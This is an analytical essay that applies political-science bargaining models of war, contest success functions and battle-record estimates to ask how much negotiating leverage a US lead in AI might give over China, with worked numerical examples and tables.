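# How much bargaining leverage an AI lead buys: estimates from bargaining models of war

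## What a settlement has to do with who would win a war

Bargaining models of war, used in political science and economics, treat war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing and either could fight for it, so each compares any proposed deal with what it would expect to get from a war. The terms they settle on therefore depend on who would win, even when nobody fights. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) traces how the field's widely used textbooks moved to this account from an older one, in which states fought because they gained from victory. Lake and Wan write that, in the bargaining account, power affects who gains more in a settlement but not how likely war is.

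Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, judges in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead of China in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Suppose the American lead grows, and Washington asks for better terms in a dispute with China, such as one over control of a stretch of sea or a ceiling on missiles. How much better can the terms get, and do they improve a little with every further gain in AI or only once the lead reaches a certain size?

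Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the bargaining literature to an American lead in powerful AI. They note that a small lead might compound into a much larger one, but they worry that frightened rivals would attack before it did. They do not estimate how large the concessions a leader could extract would be, and they think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcome on all others and keep doing so) is possible.

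### The model

The starting idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", because what one side can get depends on what the other chooses to do. Two enemies who could fight a ruinous war share an interest in avoiding it. Schelling used "strategy" to mean the "exploitation of potential force". He compared war to a strike, which may succeed without ever taking place.

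Thirty-five years later Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the idea into a model small enough to work through by hand. Take a good worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. It could be territory, or a bundle of rights that two states dispute. The state ahead in AI, the leader (L), gets a share x, and its rival (R) gets 1 − x. If they fight, the leader wins with probability p, the war odds, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs the leader c_L and the rival c_R, whoever wins. The leader's value for war is then

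p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_L = p − c_L

and the rival's, by the same sum, is 1 − p − c_R. The leader will refuse any deal that leaves it with less than p − c_L, since it could do better by fighting. The rival will refuse any deal that leaves it with less than 1 − p − c_R, which means any deal that gives the leader more than p + c_R. Between those two limits lies the bargaining range, all the divisions that both sides prefer to war.

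As long as war has costs, the range is never empty. The two states' expected payoffs from fighting add up to 1 − c_L − c_R, which is less than the 1 they have between them in peace. If they avoid war, they can share the difference, c_L + c_R, which is also the width of the range. That width does not depend on p, so a stronger leader shifts the whole range upward without narrowing it, at least until the range reaches the end of the scale.

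In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement or go to war. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, so neither should accept less than that, and any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

The costs measure the damage of war relative to the value of the thing in dispute, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if a war would do little harm. The same war might have a cost of 0.1 in a dispute over a continent and 2 in a dispute over a reef. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on these models, shows that if costs are high enough for both sides, the range covers every possible division, and neither state would fight over any of them.

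A base example fixes the numbers. They are round figures that keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and nobody has measured them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Status quo share: the part of the good that the leader holds before bargaining | 0.5 |
| p | War odds: the probability that the leader would win | 0.5 |
| c_L | The leader's war costs, as a fraction of the value of the good | 0.1 |
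| c_R | The rival's war costs, on the same scale | 0.1 |
| p − c_L to p + c_R | Bargaining range | 0.4 to 0.6 |

War is worth 0.4 to each state, and each already has 0.5. Neither would start one.

### Leverage and war odds

Leverage here means the improvement in agreed terms that the leader secures because of what it could get by fighting. It excludes other gains from an AI lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips and licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. If China made concessions to buy more of these chips, the United States would gain from its technology, but that gain would not count as leverage because it has nothing to do with war.

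Leverage is also different from the odds of winning a war, and confusing the two will usually make an estimate too high. Slantchev separates the distribution of power (p) from the distribution of territory (q), and argues that if the existing division of territory lies inside the bargaining range, it will not change. Moving it in either direction would make one state worse off, so that state would refuse, and the other would rather accept the refusal than go to war.

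If better AI raises the leader's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.55, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war moves to 0.45–0.65. The leader's existing half share is still inside that range, so it has gained no leverage, even though it is now more likely than its rival to win. If its chance rises to 0.8 instead, the range becomes 0.7–0.9. War is then worth 0.7 to the leader, which holds only 0.5, so its threat to fight is credible, meaning that it would want to carry out the threat if the rival refused. Any deal must now give the leader at least 0.7. The rise of 0.3 in its chance of winning has given it leverage of between 0.2 and 0.4.

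Even a leader that is certain to win a war may have to settle for less than everything. With p = 1, the leader's share in a settlement ranges from 0.9 to 1. The rival can hold out for as much as 0.1 because the leader would lose that much by conquering it.

How the two states bargain determines where in the range a deal falls. In Fearon's model, one state moves first and takes as much as it chooses, and the other must accept the result or fight. If the leader moves first, it takes everything up to p + c_R. In the base example that is 0.6, even though the leader would have kept its existing half rather than go to war. Each further rise in p increases its share by the same amount. In a footnote, Fearon mentions that Robert Powell, the other main builder of these models, had analysed a version in which both states must agree to any change.

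Whether a model lets the leader seize what it wants or requires the rival's consent matters as much as any number in the estimate, because it largely determines whether terms shift gradually or stay fixed for a while. A leader can seize an island, but it needs a rival's consent to get a signature on a missile treaty or cooperation with inspectors. Much of what a state might want from an AI lead requires such consent, so the consent version seems the better starting point, with seizure as the exception for disputes over things a navy can occupy.

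Seizure can also lead to a war that neither government chose. Schelling described a buyer and a seller haggling by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, so the sale falls through. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) surveys models that apply this idea to states, where each tries to commit itself to a demand before the other can. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3, both succeed 9 per cent of the time, and the states go to war.

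### Why anyone fights

If a deal that both sides prefer to war always exists, war is hard to explain, and Fearon set out to solve this puzzle. Governments know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, which they could avoid by agreeing to the settlement that the war would lead to. The familiar answer, that no world government restrains states, explains why they can fight but not why they would go to war for a division they could have agreed on at the start. Mutual expectations of gain don't explain it either when the two states agree on the odds. They cannot both prefer war to every available deal, because their values for war add up to less than 1.

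Fearon gives two main answers. One is private information, meaning that each government knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to exaggerate or hide them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

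The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later want to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. A declining state may then start a preventive war. It fears a later attack less than the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. Powell later worked out how large and fast the shift in power must be to cause such a war. An AI lead can cause both problems because it is hard to judge from outside and liable to grow.

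### What the model assumes

Each state in the model is a single actor with a single set of interests. Fearon says this sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens, which he considers very important in practice. The assumption has a further weakness for AI, because companies, not the US government, are building the most capable systems. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy what the companies make, and that rivals may not distinguish between the two anyway. They cite research which found that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. That is a fair reply about rivals' beliefs, but it does less to show that Washington could turn a company's lead into military strength on demand.

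The model also assumes that both sides know what the good is worth and can divide it as finely as they like. Fearon considers whether war could happen because some issues can't be divided, such as which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He finds this the least convincing explanation for war, because states can add side payments or link one issue to another. The assumption that both sides know what the good is worth may be harder to justify. Patell and Guest observe that if powerful AI brought enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today could seem trivial. A cost or a prize fixed at today's value would then be wrong.

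The model treats war as an all-or-nothing contest that ends the game, but real wars often stop at a line in the middle. The model can still represent such wars if p is read as the expected division. A state that is indifferent to risk values an even chance of winning everything the same as a certain stalemate at the halfway line. A state that dislikes risk will give up something to avoid the gamble, which widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to war.

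A more serious simplification is that the odds do not depend on who strikes first. Fearon works out what happens when they do. Suppose that in the base example the leader's odds are 0.55 if it attacks and 0.45 if it waits for the rival to attack. A deal holds only if neither side would gain by striking first, so the range of deals shrinks to 0.45 to 0.55, half its original width. If the gap between the leader's odds when it attacks and when it waits exceeds 0.2, the sum of the two sides' costs, no deal holds. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains actual wars, including July 1914, and expects first-strike advantages to do harm by leaving less room for agreement.

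Finally, the model assumes that peace costs nothing. Slantchev points out that states often have to pay for the forces that maintain a settlement, and that if the cost is high enough, one of them may prefer to fight once and end the expense. In that case the bargaining range may not exist.

Baliga and Sjöström list most of these simplifications for their baseline model and note that other researchers have relaxed every one on their list. Lake and Wan regard rationality as the assumption most open to challenge. Fearon points out that if governments reasoned as the model requires, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them lower their estimate of their chance of winning a war. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although governments very commonly revised their view of a rival's willingness to fight. This matters for estimates of leverage because the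 calculation gives the terms that two clear-headed governments would reach, whereas a rival that misjudges p will bargain from its own figure.

Estimating leverage takes four steps. The first is to fix the starting terms, q, and find how high the leader's odds of winning a war must rise before those terms change. The second is to turn the AI lead into a value for those odds, p, and check it against past crises and wars. The third is to set c_L and c_R, with nuclear retaliation included. The fourth is to adjust the result for a rival that does not know how strong the leader is, for what both sides learn once fighting begins, for a lead that both expect to grow, and for third powers that might side against the leader.

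## Finding the point at which a growing advantage starts to change the terms

Suppose a lead in AI raises the leader's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to just over 0.6. In the base example, each state holds half of the good and would lose 0.1 by fighting. The leader's share could then stay at about 0.5, rise to about 0.6 or jump to 0.7. The same model gives all three results, depending on who makes the offer and what happens if the talks fail.

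### When the rival makes the offer

In some disputes, talks can fail without a war, and the leader then keeps its half. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than accept the status quo. The leader is dissatisfied when p − c_L > q, which in the base example means its chance of winning is above 0.6. Below that point, its threat to fight is a bluff, and a rival that knows the numbers will ignore it.

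The rival is dissatisfied when 1 − p − c_R > 1 − q, which is true only when the leader's probability of winning is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, neither state is dissatisfied, so the terms don't change.

Once the odds pass 0.6, the rival has to concede something. Powell finds that it will offer p − c_L, because a smaller offer would bring war and a larger one would give away more than it needs to. At p = 0.8 the rival offers 0.7 and keeps 0.3, whereas it could expect only 0.1 from fighting. The difference of 0.2 is what the two states together save by avoiding war, and the rival keeps all of it. Above 0.6, each extra point in the odds adds a point to the leader's share, so the terms change gradually.

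The threshold depends on how the model treats the costs of war and on the leader's attitude toward risk. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), war destroys a fraction d of the good, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to a leader who wins with probability p. If war destroys a fifth of the good, the threshold is p = 0.625, and above it each 0.1 increase in p adds only 0.08 to the leader's share.

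Risk aversion matters more. In Powell's 1996 model, the leader compares war with the value it places on its present share, and a state that dislikes risk values half of the good at more than half as much as all of it. If value rises with the square root of the share, half is worth about 0.71 of the whole, and the chance of winning above which the leader prefers war rises from 0.6 to about 0.81. A fairly content, risk-averse government may therefore gain nothing from a large military advantage.

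The model implies that the rival always prefers to concede, however much it has to give up, as long as fighting is costly and both states know the numbers. This is hard to reconcile with history. Powell thinks it gives a strange reading of 1939, when Britain's growing certainty about what Hitler wanted made it more willing to fight. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." The formula p − c_L is most reliable for limited demands, where a concession would not put the rival's survival in question.

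### When the leader makes a final demand

If the leader names the terms, the rival can accept or refuse, and after a refusal the leader can attack or drop the matter. At odds below 0.6 the leader would drop it, so the rival refuses any demand above 0.5. At odds above 0.6 the leader would attack, so the rival accepts any demand up to p + c_R. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) gives the same limit for the standard ultimatum game, in which refusal always leads to war. Combining this limit with Powell's test of dissatisfaction means that the leader's share jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 as the odds pass 0.6.

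The terms start to change at p = q + c_L. At that point the rival will accept a leader's share of up to q + c_L + c_R, so the leader's share jumps by c_L + c_R, the total cost of the war. If the leader starts with a share of 0.5 and war would cost each state 0.2, nothing changes until the leader's odds of winning reach 0.7, when its share jumps to 0.9. Higher costs for the leader make the jump later and larger, while higher costs for the rival only make it larger. With the same starting share, if war would cost the leader 0.5 or more, even certain victory would not make its threat credible.

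Seizure, as in Fearon's model, has no such threshold, because the rival would have to start the war.

Any leader would like to claim that its demand is final, because a final demand is worth much more than waiting for an offer, but the claim is hard to sustain. In Powell (1996), *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, the two states take turns making offers, and either can fight when it is answering one. Suppose the leader has a 0.8 chance of winning a war and opens by demanding 0.9. The rival counters by offering it 0.7. War is also worth 0.7 to the leader, so it has no reason to fight. The rival knows this and never accepts 0.9.

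Moving first does not help the leader in that game. If a round of delay reduces the value of future payoffs by 1 per cent, the leader can get at most 0.698 with an opening demand. This is slightly below its value for war because a rival that refuses keeps its half for another round.

Fey and colleagues let the state making the demand propose again after a refusal instead of fighting. When delay does little harm, the outcome is close to that of a single ultimatum. The leader keeps its advantage because the rival in this model can only respond to proposals, not make them, which explains the apparent conflict with the previous finding. Whether a demand works as an ultimatum therefore depends on whether the rival can make a counteroffer. A short deadline may prevent one, and so may the leader's inability to keep its forces deployed for long.

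Fey and colleagues also consider Schelling's fear that a rival that gives in will immediately face a second demand. They find that it will not, even if the leader was initially unsure how much war would cost the rival. The leader has already demanded the most that a rival willing to accept would concede, and the rival's acceptance gives the leader no reason to demand more. This result holds only while the odds of winning a war stay the same.

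### When failure to agree means war

Some disputes cannot stay where they are. Two armies may already be fighting, or both states may have mobilised and be unable to wait. If failure to agree means war, the status quo share drops out of the calculation, because neither state can go back to it. A common way to predict the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, which picks the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallback as large as possible. Here the fallback is war, so the product is

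(x − p + c_L) × (p + c_R − x)

and it is largest at the midpoint of the bargaining range. The leader gets its value for war plus half of what the two states save by not fighting:

x = (p − c_L) + ½(c_L + c_R) = p + ½(c_R − c_L)

If war would cost both sides the same, the leader's share equals p, its probability of winning. The share therefore rises with p from the start, without a threshold or jump. If war would cost the rival 0.3 and the leader 0.1, the leader gets p + 0.1 for any p up to 0.9.

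The even split is an assumption. Trager notes in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that both sides tend to share the savings when both take part in the bargaining, or when the good is only partly divisible, but this doesn't imply any particular fraction. If the leader gets a fraction s of the savings, its share of the good is p − c_L + s(c_L + c_R). An analyst who knows little about s can try several values.

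An estimate described as using "Nash bargaining" may still have a threshold, depending on the fallback. The Nash solution also appears in Powell's game of alternating offers, but there the status quo continues while the states talk, and either can leave the talks to go to war. The difference matters most when a deal would create something new. Suppose each state has 0.4 now, and an agreement would raise the total from 0.8 to 1. With no threats, they would split the gain evenly and end with 0.5 each. If the leader has a 0.55 chance of winning, war is worth 0.45 to it, which is more than it has now. Its threat still adds nothing, because it can get 0.5 without threatening war.

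The table gives the leader's share in the base example under each setup.

| War odds (p) | Rival makes the offer | Leader makes a final demand | Failure means war, savings split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
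| 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### The gap between power and benefits

Each row of the table shows a single bargain that starts from an even division. A lead that grows over several years would produce a series of bargains, with each settlement becoming the status quo for the next. If the rival makes the offers, the first concession leaves the leader indifferent between peace and war. Any further rise in the leader's odds of winning then changes the terms immediately, so the leader has to cross the threshold only once.

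Final demands work differently. A leader that takes 0.7 when its odds pass 0.6 has no credible threat again until they pass 0.8, when it can jump to 0.9. The terms climb a staircase with steps of 0.2. Over the whole climb the leader gains about as much as its odds have risen, but a lead that stops partway up a step earns nothing for the last part of its growth. (This treats each bargain separately, as if neither state were looking ahead to the next.)

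The same rules imply that a temporary lead can leave a permanent gain. Suppose the leader's odds of winning a war rise to 0.8, the rival makes concessions that bring the leader's share to 0.7, and then the rival catches up and the odds return to 0.5. War is now worth 0.4 to the rival, which holds only 0.3, so its threat to fight is credible. The leader has to give back only 0.1, which leaves it with 0.6, or 0.1 more than it had before the lead.

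A mismatch between power and benefits therefore moves the terms in a lasting dispute. Powell measures this mismatch as |p − q|, the distance between a state's chance of winning and the share it already holds. He connects the idea to the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who argued that the great wars over international order come when the benefits fixed by the last such war no longer match the distribution of power. On this view, peace is safest when the stronger state already holds the larger share, and neither an even balance of power nor the dominance of one state has a special tendency to keep the peace. Powell added that statistical studies of power and war had generally not controlled for the status quo.

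He also calculated how the risk of war grows with the mismatch when each state is unsure of the other's costs. If those costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of war is the mismatch minus its square, so a mismatch of 0.2 gives a 16 per cent chance. The risk levels off at 25 per cent once the mismatch reaches 0.5. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed spread of costs, but the minimum at p = q does not.

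The same improvement in the odds of winning a war can therefore be worth a lot to one state and nothing to another. Suppose AI raises a state's odds from 0.6 to 0.75, its war costs are 0.1 and the rival makes the offers. If the state already holds 0.7 of what is in dispute, its odds must pass a threshold of 0.8 before it can demand more, so it gains nothing. If it holds 0.4, the threshold is 0.5, which its odds had already passed, so the share it can claim rises from 0.5 to 0.65. To the extent that existing arrangements already favour the United States, an American lead would yield less leverage than a Chinese lead of the same size.

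### Demands with no halfway point

So far the states could divide the good at any point, but some demands are all-or-nothing. Suppose the leader wants a ban on a class of AI training runs, which the rival can only accept or reject. The leader's share of the good is 0 without the ban and 1 with it.

If war costs each state 0.1, the leader would rather fight than go without the ban once its odds of winning pass 0.1, but the rival would rather fight than accept the ban until the leader's odds pass 0.9. Between those points, no available settlement is acceptable to both, so they go to war. If war costs each state 0.6, the leader's threat becomes credible only when its odds reach 0.6, and by then the rival prefers the ban to a war. The outcome switches from no ban to a ban at that point, although the leader's odds have risen smoothly.

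A halfway option makes this less severe. Suppose the rival could also accept a ban on only the largest runs, worth 0.5 to the leader, and war costs each state 0.3. A rival making the offers would concede the partial ban once the leader's odds of winning passed 0.3, and the full ban once they passed 0.8. More generally, there is always an option both states prefer to war as long as the gap between neighbouring options is no larger than the war's total cost. Higher war costs therefore make lumpy issues less dangerous, though the terms still change in steps.

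How divisible an issue is depends partly on the negotiators. Fearon suggests that states could take turns or draw lots when they cannot divide something, and he attributes disputes that seem to allow no compromise more to domestic politics than to the issues themselves. A training ban, for example, could expire after two years or exempt some kinds of model. The leader could also offer something in exchange for the ban, such as licences for advanced chips, but the value of those licences must then be subtracted from the estimate of its gain. A leader that secures a ban worth 1 and gives up licences worth 0.3 gains 0.7.

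Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Even if the ban is all or nothing, the two states could draw lots for it, giving the leader the same chance of winning the draw as it has of winning a war. If that chance is 0.8 and war costs each side 0.1, the draw is worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.2 to the rival, while war is worth 0.7 and 0.1, so both should prefer the draw. But if the rival wins it, the leader is left with nothing and still has a war worth 0.7 available, so it would attack, and the rival can foresee this. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

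His argument is logically convincing, and it draws attention to whether the leader could make itself abide by a result it disliked. But an estimate still has to include the steps, because governments very rarely draw lots over security. Until some arrangement holds both sides to a division, the analyst has to work with the options actually on offer.

### Choosing a setup

The choice comes down to facts about the dispute that an analyst can usually find out before estimating any odds.

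1. Write down what each state would have if the talks failed and nobody attacked. That gives q. For a proposed ban on training runs, the rival would simply go on training, so the leader's q on that issue is 0 however much it holds elsewhere.
2. Ask whether that situation could last. A border that has held for decades can last, and so can the absence of a treaty. If the situation can last, compare p with q + c_L. Below that figure leverage is zero and the calculation stops. If the states really would fight unless they settled, use p + ½(c_R − c_L) instead.
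3. Where p is above the threshold, ask whether the rival could answer a demand with an offer of its own. It usually can, which makes p − c_L the better central estimate and p + c_R an upper limit. If the leader could seize the thing outright, use p + c_R and ignore the threshold.
4. List the settlements that the two states could actually sign, and keep only those that fall within the bargaining range.
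5. Run the same setup with the odds as they stood before the AI lead. In the base example, the seizure version implies that a leader with even odds could already take an extra 0.1. If it has not tried, either the setup is wrong for this dispute or the assumed cost of war to the rival is too high. If the terms should already have moved for reasons unrelated to AI, count only the further change as the effect of the lead.

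The most common mistake is to assume that the terms change by as much as p. An analyst who concludes that AI has raised the leader's odds of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, and so reports a gain of ten points in the terms, has assumed that the states will fight if they fail to agree, that war costs them the same and that they split the savings from avoiding it evenly. In the base example, the correct figure is zero if the dispute can stay as it is. This method can also underestimate the gain. If the leader can make a truly final demand, raising its odds from 0.6 to 0.65 increases its share from 0.5 to 0.75, five times the increase in its odds.

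## Turning an AI lead into odds of winning

In a dispute where the status quo can continue, the leader in the base example gains nothing until its chance of winning a war passes 0.6. To raise the chance that far, an AI lead first has to make the leader's forces more capable, for instance by helping them find targets faster or break into the rival's networks. That extra capability then has to improve the leader's chance of winning enough to pass 0.6.

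Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, divide the problem in the same way. States first produce military capability from labour, equipment and technology, much as firms produce goods. The opposing capabilities of two enemies then determine each side's probability of winning. Economists have worked out the mathematics of this second step thoroughly but have rarely tested it on real battles. This section begins with the second step because it shows how much extra capability a leading state needs.

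### From capability to odds

A contest success function is a formula that turns two sides' military capabilities into a probability of winning. The most common one, the ratio form, gives the leader's odds as

p = M_L^m / (M_L^m + M_R^m)

where M_L and M_R are the capabilities of the leader and the rival, and m is the decisiveness of the contest. If m is close to zero, the outcome is nearly a coin toss however strong either side is. The higher m is, the more a small advantage changes the odds. A leader with twice its rival's capability has odds of 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67, when m is 1, and 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80, when m is 2.

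| Decisiveness (m) | p at a ratio of 1.25 | p at 1.5 | p at 2 | p at 4 | Ratio needed for p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.11 |

A leader 25% stronger than its rival passes the threshold if m is 2 but not if m is 1. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything about the AI lead and still disagree about whether it gives the leader any leverage.

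The formula also assumes that equal forces have equal chances, which is doubtful when one of them is attacking. A leader that threatens war to change the status quo would usually have to attack. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version that gives one side's capability extra weight. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) is about an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If m is 1 and the defender's capability is multiplied by three, the leader needs a capability ratio of 4.5, instead of 1.5, to reach odds of 0.6. That ratio is probably too high for a whole war, since an attacker can choose where to concentrate its forces. But an estimate that ignores the defender's advantage will tend to overstate the leader's odds.

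### Other ways to compare two forces

The ratio form has an odd implication. A state that commits no forces loses everything, however little its enemy commits. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic, because even an unopposed conqueror has to pay to find and extract the spoils, so a state that surrenders usually keeps something. He proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two forces:

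p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(M_R − M_L)))

Here k does the job that m does in the ratio form.

Hirshleifer's second reason for preferring the logistic form was that he believed an army gains enormously when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. In that form, a side's chance of winning rises fastest when the two forces are equal. In the ratio form, it rises fastest while the side adding forces is still the weaker one. When m is 2, for example, that side's chance of winning at that point is only 0.25. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) makes the same case for the difference form and cites Clausewitz in support.

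Hirshleifer wanted to keep the ratio form, which he expected to suit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that keep working. He expected the difference form to suit wars in which the losing side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired.

The difference form has its own problem when forces vary greatly in size. If k is 0.01, a side with 200 units against 100 has odds of 0.73, and so does a side with 10,100 units against 10,000. The ratio form with m = 1 is far more believable, giving 0.67 in the first case and barely more than 0.50 in the second.

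The difference form becomes the ratio form if it takes the logarithm of each side's capability as its input. Choosing between them is therefore partly a choice of scale for measuring strength, and AI has no natural scale. If one country's best model scores 150 on a benchmark index and another's scores 140, the ratio of 1.07 is meaningless because whoever built the index chose where its zero lies.

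The step function is the extreme case, in which the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer connects it with the combat equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. In the best-known version, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at them. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally good ones to the end, the larger force wins with 600 left, since 1,000² − 800² = 600². The equations have no random element, so the larger force wins every time. Hirshleifer adds in a note that the step function is the limit of the ratio form as m grows without bound.

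Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, warns that this reading can mislead. Lanchester's equations approximate a random process, and the approximation works well when armies are large and unevenly matched. When armies are nearly equal, luck can decide the result, but this is where the step function jumps from certain defeat to certain victory.

Real battles also don't follow the equations closely. Researchers have fitted them to Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, often with unsatisfactory results, which *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* attributes to the randomness of combat. *Lanchester combat models*, an introduction to the subject, adds that the equations describe "constant tactically-blind slaughter", during which nobody keeps accurate records. In estimates of leverage, the step function is best used as an extreme case that shows the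 most a small lead could do.

Lanchester's equations do show why it matters whether AI improves each weapon or increases the number of weapons. When every unit can fire at every enemy, strength rises with the square of numbers but only in proportion to the quality of each unit. Software that makes each drone twice as effective then adds only as much strength as 41 per cent more drones. Where units cannot concentrate their fire, as in guerrilla fighting, doubling quality adds as much strength as doubling numbers.

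### What battle records show about decisiveness

Hwang estimated m from two sets of battles, allowing for differences between the armies. The odds in the table assume armies that are otherwise equal.

| Battles | Measure of strength | Estimate of m (standard error) | p at a ratio of 2 | Ratio needed for p = 0.6 | Results predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 in seventeenth-century Europe | Number of troops | 0.70 (0.12) | 0.62 | 1.78 | 68% |
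| 188 in the Second World War | Ratio of combat power | 3.42 (0.68) | 0.91 | 1.13 | 84% |

The two estimates differ by much more than chance could explain. In the base example, a leader needs to be 78 per cent stronger before its threat becomes credible under the first estimate, but only 13 per cent stronger under the second.

Hwang also tested which formula fits the seventeenth-century battles better, using a general formula that becomes the difference form when its parameter is 0 and the ratio form when it is 1. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which clearly favours the ratio form. Hwang could not run the same test on the Second World War battles because those records give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, report that attempts in other fields to choose between such formulas have been inconclusive,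 and that a conclusive choice would need unrealistic amounts of data.

The later estimate of war's decisiveness is about five times the seventeenth-century one. Some of the increase may be real, but the two estimates measure strength differently. The earlier one uses a count of troops, which leaves out weapons, training and supplies. An incomplete measure usually makes strength look less important than it was, which would push the earlier estimate down.

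The bias in the later data may run the other way. Jia and Skaperdas discuss the main collection of battle records, compiled by the American military historian Trevor Dupuy's organisation. The historians who scored each army's morale and leadership already knew who had won, so they may have given winners higher marks. Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias is not severe. They also note that commanders add or withdraw forces as a battle develops, so the result can affect measured strength as well as depend on it.

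These estimates are also for battles, many of which lasted a day or so, while leverage depends on the odds of winning a war. Suppose the leader has 50% more troops than its rival. With m at 0.70, it wins a single battle with probability 0.57. If the first side to win three battles wins the war, and the battles are independent, its probability of winning the war is 0.63. The ratio form gives the same probability for a single contest when m is about 1.3, so the war is nearly twice as decisive as each battle. Real battles are not independent, though, because a losing army can fall back to better ground, and its government can find new allies or mobilise more people.

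For a war between large modern states, calculating the odds with m at 1, 2 and 4 covers most of the range this evidence supports. If leverage appears only when m is 4, the estimate depends on an assumption that nobody has tested on a war involving advanced AI.

### From AI to capability

There is little evidence from past battles that better technology leads directly to victory. Jia and Skaperdas reproduce the results of Rotte and Schmidt (2002), who used Dupuy's records to estimate what raised an attacker's chance of success. Superior leadership added 45 percentage points, morale 27, intelligence 26 and logistics 20. The estimated effect of superior technology was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

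The same worry about hindsight applies to these figures, especially those for leadership and morale. Armies that met in battle may also have rarely differed enough in technology for the effect to show. Still, the results suggest asking what AI would improve. A system that gives commanders better intelligence or keeps units supplied would improve things that have mattered in the past.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that an AI model's military importance depends on whether it changes the rate at which each side can destroy the other's forces for a given cost, and that the model's size and sophistication are poor guides to this. A modest model that lets a drone costing thousands of dollars destroy a vehicle costing millions may matter more than a much larger one. The paper uses this argument to criticise regulation based on model scale, but it applies equally to estimates of leverage. The country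 with the best general-purpose model may not have the best guidance software for cheap drones, or the factories to build them.

### How a gradual gain can produce a jump

Steady improvement in AI may change its military effect abruptly. Suppose a cyber operation against the rival's air defences takes 32 steps, all of which must succeed. If an AI system gets each step right with probability 0.90, the operation succeeds with probability 0.90³², or about 3 per cent. At 0.95 per step the figure is 19 per cent, and at 0.98 it is 52 per cent. Thirty-two steps is a reasonable length to consider because the UK AI Security Institute's tests of AI models in April and May 2026 included a simulated network attack of that length. However, success on a test network would not guarantee success against alert defenders in wartime.

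Suppose that a successful operation would raise the leader's odds of winning the wider war from 0.5 to 0.7, and that a failed one would leave it no worse off. With a reliability of 0.90 per step, the leader's overall odds are 0.507, well below the threshold. With 0.98 they are 0.605, just above it. In that case, the leader's share in the base example rises from 0.5 to about 0.7 if it can make a final demand, but only to 0.505 if the rival makes the offers.

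The argument is weaker where the attacker can try again. If each of twenty independent attempts has a 3 per cent chance of success, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the system can notice a mistake and retry the failed step once, a reliability of 0.90 per attempt becomes 0.99 per step, and the whole operation succeeds 72 per cent of the time. A less reliable system may therefore already be dangerous when it can work quietly for months. The jump in the odds of success is sharpest in a surprise attack, where the first failure alerts the rival.

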